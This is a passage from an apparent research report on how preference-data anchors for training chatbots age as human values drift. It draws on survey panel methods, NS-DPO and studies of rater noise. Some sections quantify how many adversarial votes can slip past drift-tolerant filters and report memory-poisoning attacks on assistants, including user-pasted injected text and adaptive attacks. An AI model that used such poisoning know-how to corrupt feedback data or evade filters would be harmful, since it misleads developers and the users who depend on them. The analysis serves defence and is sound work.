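For a batch of 500 comparisons and a match rate of 80%, two standard errors are 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 3.6 points. With δ at 0.5 points a month, the tolerance grows as follows. The last column shows the share of the batch that an attacker could fill with votes that always contradict the anchor before the expected gap reached the limit, assuming that honest users have not changed. All the figures are illustrative.

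| Age of anchor | Tolerance | Lowest match rate accepted | False votes that fit within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3.6 points | 76.4% | 4.5% |
| 3 months | 5.1 points | 74.9% | 6.4% |
| 12 months | 9.6 points | 70.4% | 12% |
| 24 months | 15.6 points | 64.4% | 19.5% |

A batch from the raters who now match 65% of the time would pass if the reference set were 24 months old. At 12 months the rule would flag it, because a fall of 15 points in one year is faster than the assumed drift rate allows. The last column shows how this extra room also helps an attacker, who can supply about one vote in sixteen without being flagged at three months and about one in five at two years. The rule cannot limit the extra room to honest users because it has no way to identify them.

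The same trade-off appears when a developer screens individual raters. With 50 comparisons per rater, two standard errors are 11.3 points, and the tolerance after two years is 23.3 points. The developer then rejects raters with 28 or fewer matches instead of 35 or fewer. This lowers the rejection rate for honest raters who match 65% of the time from 81% to 12%, but raises the pass rate for raters who guess from about 0.1% to 16%.

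The result depends on δ, which the developer has to assume or measure. The right value seems to differ sharply between kinds of question. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and may also vote that both are bad. They selected votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month.

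People's preferences between models changed much less. Among voters in 2024 who picked a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point a month, so a δ of 0.5 would have covered any drift. It would not have covered the rise in verdicts that both answers were bad. For the same pair, the share of those verdicts was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, but the tolerance in the table's example would have been only 11.1 points after those 15 months. An anchor of absolute judgements ("is this acceptable?") may therefore expire well before an anchor of comparisons.

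But a steady average can hide changes that cancel out. If users came to prefer blunter advice about work and gentler advice about health, the stronger model could win just as often as before. The stronger model's share was also less steady in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points after May, when the site had few votes on a small set of early models, and levelled off from December. A developer would need a drift rate for the specific subject, which Chen and colleagues did not set out to measure.

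Agreement can also fall because the reference data is outdated, even when annotators are honest and their judgments haven't drifted. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters, and tests its reward models on later batches of preference data. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the static comparisons in the latest batch it had learned from. For the October, November and December batches, it agreed on only 56% to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The first drop, of 15 points, came in less than a month, and the annotation guidelines stayed nearly the same throughout.

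That is far too quick for any plausible change in values, and another result makes drift an unlikely explanation. A later reward model, trained on all four batches, agreed with annotators on 74% or 75% of the comparisons in each batch. If people had reversed their preferences on similar questions, it would have been hard to fit one model to both the old and new answers. More likely, the later batches contained different kinds of conversation, and the September model had not learned how people judged those. The age-dependent tolerance would still have flagged the October batch. The rule makes sense only if new raters answer the same comparisons that are in the anchor, so that different questions can't explain a difference in their answers.

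### Trusting recent feedback instead

The opposite policy is to have no fixed standard and to give more weight to newer feedback. Son and colleagues, whose time-dependent version of the Bradley-Terry formula came up earlier, built a training method on it called non-stationary direct preference optimisation, or NS-DPO. It keeps DPO's usual penalty for each comparison and multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with age:

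loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × penalty

Here t is the time step at which the rater made the choice, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from the most recent step has a weight of 1, one from about 14 steps earlier has half that weight, and one from 99 steps earlier has less than 1% of it. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO, which weights all comparisons equally.

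Son and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one at time T, judged by current preferences. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the usual bounds for unchanging preferences. The proof assumes a known limit on the total drift over the period. This limit has the same role as δ in the tolerance rule. A higher limit calls for a lower γ, which makes the method forget faster.

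The main NS-DPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on datasets with 100 time steps and simulated preference drift. One dataset used survey questions on global issues. Preferences in the first third of the steps came from respondents in the United States, the middle third gradually blended in those of a second country (Germany, Japan or Brazil), and the last third came from that country alone. On new questions, NS-DPO predicted the second country's preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn to use it, made little difference.

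The gap was wider when preferences changed suddenly. When Son and colleagues switched from one automatic judge to another late in the period, NS-DPO led by up to 20 points, because the other methods learned mainly from the first judge's preferences, which still made up most of the data. When the target moved slowly from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points. It did as well as ordinary DPO when there was no drift, so a developer who is unsure whether preferences have changed seems to risk little by using it.

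That holds only if the feedback is honest. Son and colleagues assume that each label reflects someone's real preferences at the time, apart from ordinary randomness, and they did not test an attack. An attack would do the most damage in the latest steps, which carry the most weight. With γ at 0.95 and equal numbers of comparisons in each of 100 steps, the latest ten steps carry about 40% of the total weight. An attacker who supplies a fifth of the votes in those ten steps casts 2% of all votes but has about 8% of the influence. False votes fade at the same rate as honest ones, so the damage shrinks once the attack stops. An old anchor, however, keeps causing honest people to be rejected until somebody replaces it.

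Hossain and colleagues measured this exposure in assistants with memory. They tested several methods on 480 synthetic conversations, including 132 genuine changes of preference and 192 attempts at poisoning. A memory that favoured recent statements followed 85.7% of the genuine changes, more than any other practical method, but 51.6% of the poisoning attempts succeeded against it. A filter that accepted only statements from the user's own channel followed 74.1% of the genuine changes and cut successful poisoning to 20.0%. The filter was weakest when users unwittingly pasted an attacker's text into the conversation. Those attempts succeeded 43.6% of the time because they came through the channel the filter trusted.

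The paper's own system, CAPTURE, learns from the conversation history, holds back doubtful claims until something confirms them, and sometimes asks the user. It followed 83.5% of genuine changes and let through 11.5% of the poisoning, so better information can reduce both missed changes and accepted poisoning. However, when the attacker could study the system's released weights and adapt, CAPTURE let through 24.7% of the poisoning. The simple channel filter let through 22.1% in the same test, a difference that could be due to chance.

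### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have measured how much honest feedback a real preference anchor rejects as it ages, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown. The cutoff arithmetic and the indistinguishability argument are sound, but neither measures how far real preferences drift from a real anchor in a year.

The *CAPTURE* experiments come closest to testing this, since they measure both the rejection of genuine changes and the acceptance of fake ones. But they concern an assistant's memory of one user, not a standard for a population, and the changes in the main test were synthetic. Hossain and colleagues also collected conversations from 40 real participants, but these covered only two to three weeks, and the researchers inserted the attacks afterwards. Son and colleagues simulated drift without attackers or an anchor. The Chatbot Arena study has real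 people and more than a year of votes, but nobody verified the voters' honesty and no filter screened the votes.

A direct test would be simple. A developer would ask verified raters to judge a set of comparisons, wait a year, and put the same comparisons to them and to newly verified members of the current population. The developer would then run the old anchor's filter on the second set of answers. Every rater in the test is known to be honest, so every rejection would be a false rejection. However, suitable data is lacking. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) observes that applications built on people's moral preferences often rely on a static snapshot, taken in a single session. Even with a second session, some people would give different answers because they had been careless or undecided on one of the two days. The developer would have to separate those differences from real changes of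 mind before attributing rejections to the anchor's age.

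## Telling a change of values from noise in repeated answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues measured how often people change their answers to a moral question within two weeks, when their values have had little time to change.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinks per day before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Participants were meant to complete five sessions of 60 comparisons each, with up to three days between sessions. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

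The researchers showed six of the comparisons twice in every session, shuffling the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people would not recognise them. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four features favoured each patient. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when there were more trade-offs. Few people revise their values during a session, so different answers to the same comparison in one session are almost certainly due to noise.

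Keswani and colleagues call this response instability, and distinguish it from model instability, a change in how a person appears to weigh the features. To measure model instability, they fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They used the models from two sessions to predict answers to 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated how much the predictions agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the time between the sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

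A person can have one kind of instability without the other. Someone who always gives equal weight to waiting time and life expectancy may answer inconsistently when two patients are nearly tied, even though the fitted models hardly change. Someone who stops caring about alcohol will have a different model, but may answer all six repeated comparisons as before if other features decide them. The researchers split participants into four groups, using the median on each measure.

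| | Models agree across sessions | Models differ across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The table shows that the two kinds of instability usually occur together. It does not show that half of the people changed their values, because a split at the median puts about half of them on the unsteady side however small the changes are. People with steady answers tended to use fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. A developer would probably want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices look the same in both cases.

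Unstable answers also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the models made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 for the group that was unsteady on both measures than for the group that was steady on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was only 5 per 100, but that model made more errors than the single-person models for all four groups.

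For the least steady group, models trained on a single session also became less accurate on later questions in three of the four cases tested. Constant random noise would have made the predictions equally poor throughout, so something about these people's choices did change over the two weeks. Growing fatigue or inattention could explain this as well as a change in values could. The study shows how much noise to expect when laypeople make hypothetical choices, but it was too short to show how far people's values move in a year.

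### Repeated judgements of text

Small tests suggest that judgments of chatbot replies can be even noisier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was so low on pairs where people had first called one reply only "slightly better" that the researchers left those pairs out of their model tests.

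Noise alone could produce a figure like that. If nobody's preference changes but each answer has a 20% chance of being reversed, two answers to the same question will agree 68% of the time, because both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

A developer who ignored this noise could blame an anchor's age for rejections that would have happened in its first week. If an anchor held one person's single answer to each of 50 comparisons, that person would match an average of 34 of their own answers three days later. A rule that rejects anyone with 35 or fewer matches, like the one in the earlier screening example, would reject them about two times in three. Noise has less effect on an anchor that records the majority answer of many raters, because their individual slips partly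 cancel out.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, where someone scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" The researchers attributed nearly all the inconsistencies to people who had no real opinion, people who formed one on the spot, or flaws in the measurement. They classed only one case, or 2%, as instability in a genuine preference. The classification depends on judgement, because it is impossible to tell from two scores alone why they differ.

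People repeat some judgements more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale, then re-rated some pairs in reverse order after a delay. Every second rating was within one point of the first. This is a lenient standard, since different annotators came within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of comparisons. Still, whether two texts are similar is a more factual question than which is better, so it may be easier to answer consistently.

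Raters can also get better at a task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people identify techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after their main work. If their second labels differ, they may have learned something about the task without changing what they value.

Over longer periods, even an expert may not reproduce their own labels. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The reader annotated each myth three times, with runs between five weeks and ten months apart. Shvets measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Depending on the myth, kappa averaged between 0.47 and 0.73 for the segment boundaries, but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for the labels. The reader had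 invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the low agreement.

In two of the myths, the reader often began the same function one step earlier or later in one run than in another. In one of those myths, this happened 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. Similarly, a rater of chatbot replies might become slightly less tolerant of bluntness one month and change a dozen answers as a result. Counting those as a dozen separate signs of changed values would exaggerate the evidence. The study had only one reader, so it can't show how common such shifts are.

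### What a third round of questions adds

Survey researchers separate noise from change with panel studies, in which the same people answer the same questions in several rounds, called waves. They distinguish reliability from stability. Reliability is the share of variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than measurement noise. Stability is the correlation between people's true positions at two different times.

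Two waves provide only one correlation, which is the product of reliability and stability. A correlation of 0.60 could mean that nobody changed and reliability is 0.60, that reliability is 0.75 and stability is 0.80, or that the answers contain no noise and stability is 0.60. Adding participants makes the estimate of 0.60 more precise but does not show which explanation is right.

A third wave helps because real changes can build up over time, while fresh noise affects each wave separately. If all the disagreement is noise, answers from waves 1 and 3 should be as similar as answers from neighbouring waves. If people's true positions are steadily changing, waves 1 and 3 should be less similar. The sociologist David Heise turned this idea into a method in 1969. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, set out its equations. Write r₁₂ for the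 correlation between answers in waves 1 and 2, R for reliability, and s₁₂ for stability between those waves. Then

r₁₂ = R · s₁₂

r₂₃ = R · s₂₃

r₁₃ = R · s₁₂ · s₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only R. The stability from wave 1 to wave 3 is s₁₂ · s₂₃, so

reliability = r₁₂ · r₂₃ / r₁₃

stability from wave 1 to wave 3 = r₁₃² / (r₁₂ · r₂₃)

These made-up examples all have the same correlation between neighbouring waves.

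| r₁₂ | r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability | Stability, waves 1 to 3 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Noise only |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.64 | Noise and change |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | Change only |

A developer with only the first two waves would see no difference between these cases.

Hout and Hastings applied the method to the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, using people who answered in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for factual questions, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. So even in a professional survey, about a third of the variation in answers to a typical attitude question was noise. Using further waves, Hout and Hastings found 15 questions with reliability below 0.40 (*Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, 2016). Most of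 these concerned discrimination or racial stereotypes, so developers can expect some contested moral questions to produce especially noisy answers.

### When the formulas mislead

Heise's method makes three main assumptions. First, the noise in one wave is unrelated to people's true positions and to the noise in other waves. Second, reliability is the same in every wave. Third, a person's true position in wave 1 affects their true position in wave 3 only through their true position in wave 2. The three correlations between waves are just enough to calculate reliability and the two stabilities, so they can't also be used to test the assumptions.

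Memory can violate the first assumption. Suppose that nobody changes and the true reliability is 0.60, so all three correlations should be 0.60. If people repeat some answers they remember from the previous wave, the correlations between neighbouring waves might rise to 0.65 while r₁₃ stays at 0.60. The formulas then give a reliability of 0.70 and a stability of 0.85, which would lead the developer to mistake the effect of memory for drift.

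*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) used real and simulated data to show that even minor violations of the third assumption can badly bias the reliability estimate. It also found that estimates can vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. In the second row of the table, for example, r₁₃ is 0.48. With 404 people, as in the kidney study, a correlation of that size has a standard error of about 0.04. If r₁₃ came out at 0.44 or 0.52 by chance, the estimated stability would be 0.54 or 0.75 instead of 0.64.

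Reliability cannot exceed 1, but Hout and Hastings obtained estimates near 1.1 for five questions and 10.0 for another. The last question was about confidence in the leadership of the federal executive branch, and the president had changed between the second and third waves. The formula for reliability divides by r₁₃, so it can give an enormous estimate when answers in the first and third waves are almost uncorrelated.

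The third assumption may also fail when people return to an earlier state. Hout and Hastings suspected that people who had jobs in 2006 but lost them by 2008, during the recession, were more likely to be working in 2010 than people who had no job in either earlier year. Preferences could behave the same way. A user who has always liked gentle replies may want blunt ones during a busy period, then go back to preferring gentle ones.

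Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, found that a model like Heise's can misclassify such temporary changes as noise. They used a citation index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. The model passed a partial test made possible by the fourth year of data, but it gave the counts a reliability of about 0.64, which would mean that listing errors caused more than a third of the variation. After adding one year's counts from a second index, they found a more plausible model with a reliability of about 0.94. The chemists' output really had varied from year to year around a steadier underlying tendency to publish, and the first model had treated that variation as measurement error.

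Whether a change in answers counts as noise depends on the anchor's purpose. A temporary preference for blunt replies is real information if the developer wants to know what users want this month, but it is noise if the anchor is meant to record settled preferences.

### What long panels show

Sociologists disagree about how often adults change their views for good. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two explanations of changing answers. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and any departure from it is temporary. In the active updating model, new experiences move the baseline, and the person continues from the new position. The test is how well the first two answers predict the third:

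predicted answer 3 = α + φβ · answer 2 + (1 − φ)β · answer 1

Here α is a constant, β measures how predictable the third answer is, and φ divides the weight between the first two answers. If people only fluctuate around a baseline, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. Lasting changes make the second answer more informative than the first and push φ towards 1.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 GSS questions, each asked three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. About 40% showed no evidence of updating, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. On whether abortion should be legal after rape, for example, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two waves. If those changes were only temporary departures or errors, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given the second answer again in wave 3. In fact 147 did, and the excess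 of about 18 people, fewer than 1% of the sample, is the evidence of lasting change.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed the same 183 questions, most of them separately in three panels, for a total of 536 cases, which the paper describes as more than 500 questions. The settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel in which a question appeared for only three questions, which concerned reading newspapers, going to bars and owning a gun. The gun result is a useful check on the method, because someone who buys a gun usually still has it two years later.

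Four years may be too short to see slower changes. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six panels from five countries, which followed people for between 3 and 36 years, and found strong evidence that people keep changing as they move through life. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, compares his results with the earlier work. Of his 428 measures, 297 favoured a model with lasting individual change and 112 favoured one with settled dispositions, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

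Kiley and Vaisey also detected some lasting change on most questions, so the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Edelmann and colleagues tried to measure how much this change matters. For 609 questions from seven surveys, they excluded short-term fluctuation and split the remaining variation into lasting differences between people and steady changes within each person. Change within people accounted for 9.4% of the remaining variation for the median question, and no more than 26% for any question.

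If 30% of people prefer a blunt reply, attitudes follow a bell curve, and everyone's attitude moves towards bluntness by 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, the share rises to only about 32.5%. The earlier tolerance rule assumed a drift of half a percentage point a month, which would produce the same rise in five months.

Preferences about chatbots could change faster than the attitudes in these surveys. Edelmann and colleagues found the most individual change on questions about things that themselves change, such as political leaders and people's own finances. Standards for an acceptable reply may shift in a similar way, because people's expectations can rise as chatbots improve. The increase in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena fits that explanation, but it does not show whether individual voters changed their standards or different people began voting.

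### Drift that repeated interviews can miss

Stability can equal 1 even when everyone's preferences have changed. If every person's liking for blunt replies rises by the same amount, the people who liked them most still like them most, and the correlations stay the same. φ doesn't reflect this shift either, because the constant α in its formula absorbs it. A developer therefore has to compare average answers as well as correlations.

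Two waves of answers are enough to test whether a group's answers have shifted by more than noise would explain. Suppose that 1,000 verified raters judge the warm and blunt replies twice, and 320 switch sides. If noise affects both waves equally and causes all the switching, about 160 should switch in each direction. If 210 switch to the blunt reply and only 110 to the warm one, the group has moved 10 percentage points toward the blunt reply. Noise alone would produce such a large imbalance far less than once in a thousand times. A third wave can show whether the shift lasts.

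Even that comparison misses cohort replacement, in which a population's views change as people enter and leave it, without any individual changing their mind. American opinion on both gay marriage and marijuana shifted considerably in the years before Kiley and Vaisey's study. They found that many individuals had changed their views on gay marriage, but attributed the recent shift on marijuana mainly to generational turnover. But their 2021 analysis found signs of lasting individual change on marijuana in at least one panel, so turnover may not explain all of the shift.

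A chatbot's users can turn over much faster than a country's population. Suppose that 30% of users prefer the blunt reply. Over the next year, a representative quarter of all users leave, and 70% of the newcomers who replace them prefer the blunt reply. The overall share rises to 40% (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70%), although nobody has changed their mind.

If the developer then returns to the anchor's original raters, 30% will still prefer the blunt reply, apart from noise. Three waves of questions might produce three correlations of 0.60, and therefore a stability of 1. The developer could easily conclude that the anchor is still accurate and that the extra votes for bluntness are false, when they come from honest newcomers. So the developer also has to question newly verified members of the current population, as in the direct test described earlier.

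## Panels of verified raters interviewed over time

A developer could use a survey panel to renew an anchor. The developer would recruit, say, 500 users, check that each is a real and attentive person, and ask them to judge the anchor's comparisons. A year later, the developer would give the same comparisons to some or all of these users and to new recruits who had passed the same checks. The newest answers would become the anchor, and their differences from the older answers would show how far preferences had moved.

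This idea is borrowed from survey research. No AI developer appears to have published an account of running a preference anchor this way, and most of the evidence below comes from surveys about politics, family life and social attitudes.

### Checking the person separately from the opinion

A developer can verify raters by checking that each account belongs to a real person, that the same person is answering as last time, and that they are reading the questions. A developer can also compare raters' opinions with answers on file, as in the screening rule that came to reject 81% of honest raters after two years. Only the comparison of opinions becomes outdated when preferences change, so a developer should use only the identity and attention checks to decide who stays on the panel.

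Questions about a person's past can help confirm that the same person has come back, but honest people answer them less consistently than one might expect. In *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change*, Smith and Son (2010) compared people's GSS answers from 2006 and 2008 on 25 facts that could not have changed in between.

| Fact | Gave the same answer two years later |
|---|---|
| Gender | 99.1% |
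| Region where they lived at 16 | 95.8% |
| Year of birth | 94.2% |
| Religion in which they grew up | 89.9% |
| Mother's highest qualification | 82.1% |
| Age when their first child was born | 62.2% |
| Family's relative income when growing up | 59.6% |

Some mismatches came from errors in the survey's data entry, including all the discrepancies in gender. Suppose a developer asks for region, year of birth and mother's qualification, and treats any mismatch as a sign of an impostor. If mismatches on the three questions are independent, about 26% of honest people will fail. Allowing one mismatch cuts that to about 2%, and a stranger who has taken over the account would still have to get two of the three right.

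A person's answer to a question about the past can depend on their present views. Among people who still belonged to the religion of their youth, 94.7% named the same childhood religion both times, compared with 66.9% of those who had changed religion. A developer who used this question to verify identity would remove people who had changed religion more often than people who had not. The separation is meant to prevent this kind of error.

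Attention needs a separate check because a genuine person may stop trying. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined the records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs, with ten attention checks mixed in. The workers averaged 94.9% accuracy, but 18 lost more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. If every worker had been right 95% of the time throughout, chance would have produced only about one fall that large.

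Nine of the 18 workers had passed the attention checks. One of them passed nine of the ten checks, but this person's accuracy dropped to about 15% for part of the session before recovering midway through. Another worker, who failed the checks, was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Large declines were rare in this short, easy task, but Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

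Photographs have correct labels, so the researchers could see accuracy fall. With preferences, a developer could instead repeat a few comparisons within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did in the kidney study, and check whether a rater becomes less consistent towards the end. Both answers come from the same day, so this test does not rely on outdated data. Inconsistency should count only as weak evidence against a rater, because someone undecided between two replies will also answer inconsistently.

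### Answers written by language models

These checks assume that a person is answering. An attention check is often an instruction, such as to choose "strongly disagree" on a particular line, and a language model can follow it as well as a careful person. A model can also store an invented biography and give the same year of birth and childhood region in every wave. Real people sometimes get these wrong, so a perfect record is poor evidence that the respondent is human.

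Checking identity documents at recruitment would keep out invented people, but a real panel member could still paste each comparison into a chatbot and copy its choice. Suppose that 30% of a panel prefer the blunt reply to the panicking presenter, and that 10% of members, whose own preferences match those of the rest, let a chatbot answer for them. If the chatbot always picks the warm reply, the measured share preferring the blunt one falls to 27%. If 30% of members are doing this by the next wave, it falls to 21%. The developer would see a six-point move towards warmth even though no member had changed their mind, and would be training a chatbot on an anchor that partly records a chatbot's choices.

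A verified answer therefore needs some assurance about who produced it that day, as well as who owns the account. The GSS got this mostly by interviewing people in their homes. An online panel could supervise a random subset of raters in each wave, in person or by video, and compare their answers with everyone else's. With 100 supervised and 400 unsupervised raters, the standard error of the difference on one evenly split comparison is about 5.6 percentage points, so only a gap of 11 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Combining many comparisons would make the test more sensitive. However, people may answer differently when watched, so a gap would not prove that the unsupervised raters had used a chatbot.

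### Fixed panels, fresh samples and rotating panels

Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, distinguish several ways to measure opinion repeatedly. In a fixed panel, researchers interview the same people in every wave. In repeated cross-sections, they draw a new sample each time. In a rotating panel, they start groups of people at different times, so each wave combines experienced members with new ones.

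Fresh samples can show that a population's average has changed, but not which individuals changed. In an example from Hillygus and Snell, about 5% of voters are undecided in every poll during an election campaign, but panels show that they are not always the same people. Interviewing the same people again also makes a change in the average easier to detect, because much of the chance variation in who was sampled cancels out.

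The size of this gain depends on the overlap between waves. Suppose each wave has n people, a fraction π of them take part in both, and ρ is the correlation between their two answers. The standard deviation of answers within a wave is σ, so each wave's average has a variance of σ²/n. The people in both waves give the two averages a covariance of πρσ²/n. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

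Var(change) = 2σ²(1 − πρ) / n

When people split about evenly between two replies, σ is 0.5. With 500 people in each wave and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives these results.

| People in both waves | Standard error of the change | Change equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh samples) | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Half | 2.6 points | 5.3 points |
| Two thirds | 2.4 points | 4.9 points |
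| All (fixed panel) | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |

Fresh samples would need 1,250 people in each wave to match the precision of the fixed panel of 500. The panel's advantage is smaller when answers are noisy. If ρ were 0.3, as it might be on a contested moral question, even complete overlap would only reduce the standard error from 3.2 to 2.6 points.

Overlap does not help a developer measure preferences in a single wave, where the standard error is 2.2 points whichever design they use. It is a disadvantage when they combine two waves into one larger anchor. The average of 1,000 answers has a standard error of 1.6 points if they come from 1,000 different people, but 2.0 points if they come from 500 people asked twice, because each person's second answer partly repeats the first.

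The formula also assumes that both waves represent the population of their time, and a fixed panel stops doing so when newcomers arrive. In the earlier example of cohort replacement, the share of users who preferred the blunt reply rose from 30% to 40% because a quarter of users left and people with different tastes replaced them. A fixed panel would show no change, with a standard error of about 2 points, while fresh samples would show a 10-point rise, with a standard error of about 3. The fixed panel's estimate is more precise but misses the entire change. Adding more of the original users would reduce its standard error without correcting this bias.

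A rotating panel avoids most of this error if the developer analyses it properly. Suppose the developer replaces half of the 500 members before the second wave. Among the 250 who remain, 30% still prefer the blunt reply, compared with 40% of the 250 recruits from the current population. The simple average is 35%, which reflects only half of the change. If the developer knows when each person started using the service, they can analyse new users separately. About 62 of the recruits will be new to the service, and 70% of them will prefer the blunt reply. Giving new users a weight of one quarter, their share of the population, produces the correct figure of 40%. Because the estimate for new users comes from so few people, a developer who expects a lot of turnover may want to recruit more of them than their share of the population.

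The GSS has used overlapping panels on a large scale. It started panels of about 2,000 people in 2006, 2008 and 2010, each from that round's new national sample, and interviewed each panel again two and four years later (Morgan and Lee, 2020, *Six Alternative Weights that Adjust for Attrition*). In 2010, interviewers were therefore questioning one panel for the first time, another for the second and another for the third. If nobody had dropped out, about two thirds of the people interviewed in 2010 would also have been interviewed in 2008.

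The design ended after a cut in federal funding. For the 2014 round, the survey's managers kept the full fresh sample and finished the last interviews with the 2010 panel, but cancelled the return visits to people who had joined in 2012. That choice makes sense for a survey meant mainly to describe the current population, and for a developer whose anchor has to represent current users.

### Who drops out

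Panels lose members even when a well-funded organisation runs them. Morgan and Lee report that 63% to 65% of the people who started each GSS panel completed all three interviews over four years. Excluding people who had died, left the country or otherwise become ineligible raises this to 66% to 69%. Online panels can lose people faster. According to Hillygus and Snell, a monthly panel that the American National Election Study ran in 2008 and 2009 lost 36% of its members in less than a year.

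Attrition, the loss of panel members between waves, matters most when the people who leave have different views from those who stay. Its effects in the GSS were small after two years. Smith and Son compared people who returned with those who did not on 132 characteristics and opinions, and found reliable differences on 28. On those 28, the returning group differed from the original sample by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Among opinions, the largest errors were on drug treatment, where people who wanted more spending were underrepresented by more than 3 points. People with no opinion were no more likely to leave than anyone else.

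People who had disliked the first interview were the most likely to leave. Morgan and Lee used 21 characteristics to estimate who would drop out. People whom the interviewer had described as hostile were 44 percentage points more likely to leave than those described as friendly and interested, after allowing for the other 20 characteristics. The gap was 13 points for restless or impatient people, and 26 points between non-citizens and citizens from birth. Still, the characteristics together predicted little. The average estimated chance of leaving was 41% among people who left and 33% among those who stayed.

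Frankel and Hillygus, in *Looking Beyond Demographics*, also found that people's first experience of a survey was linked to whether they dropped out, in both the GSS and the election panel. Members of the online panel who had no internet connection at home had to use a clumsy device attached to their television, and they were more likely to drop out. People who complained about the first survey when invited to comment were also more likely to leave, as were people who had joined only for the money. The usual correction gives more weight to remaining members who match the leavers in age, sex or education, so it cannot account for these differences.

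This matters especially for a panel about chatbots, because people who have no patience for surveys may also have none for long, sympathetic replies. Suppose 150 of 500 members prefer the blunt reply and 350 the warm one. Over four years, half of the first group and 30% of the second leave. The panel then has 320 members, or 64%, much as in the GSS, but only 75 of them prefer the blunt reply. The share has fallen from 30% to 23% although nobody has changed their mind. A developer can avoid mistaking this for drift by comparing the remaining members' answers with their earlier ones, which would show no change. But the panel is still a poor anchor because it has too few people who like blunt replies.

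Some attrition is preventable. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, by Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, divides attrition into failures to locate people, to reach them and to persuade them to take part. It recommends collecting several kinds of contact details at the start, including those of a friend or relative who will know where the person has gone. In the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running panel of older Americans, members who had supplied such a contact after the 2016 interview had a response rate 18.5 percentage points higher in 2018 than members who had not. Wagner and colleagues caution that people who supply a contact may simply be more cooperative.

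The identifying details a developer collects to verify people can also help find them again later. But asking for more details makes joining more burdensome and raises worries about confidentiality, especially online, where no interviewer can explain the request.

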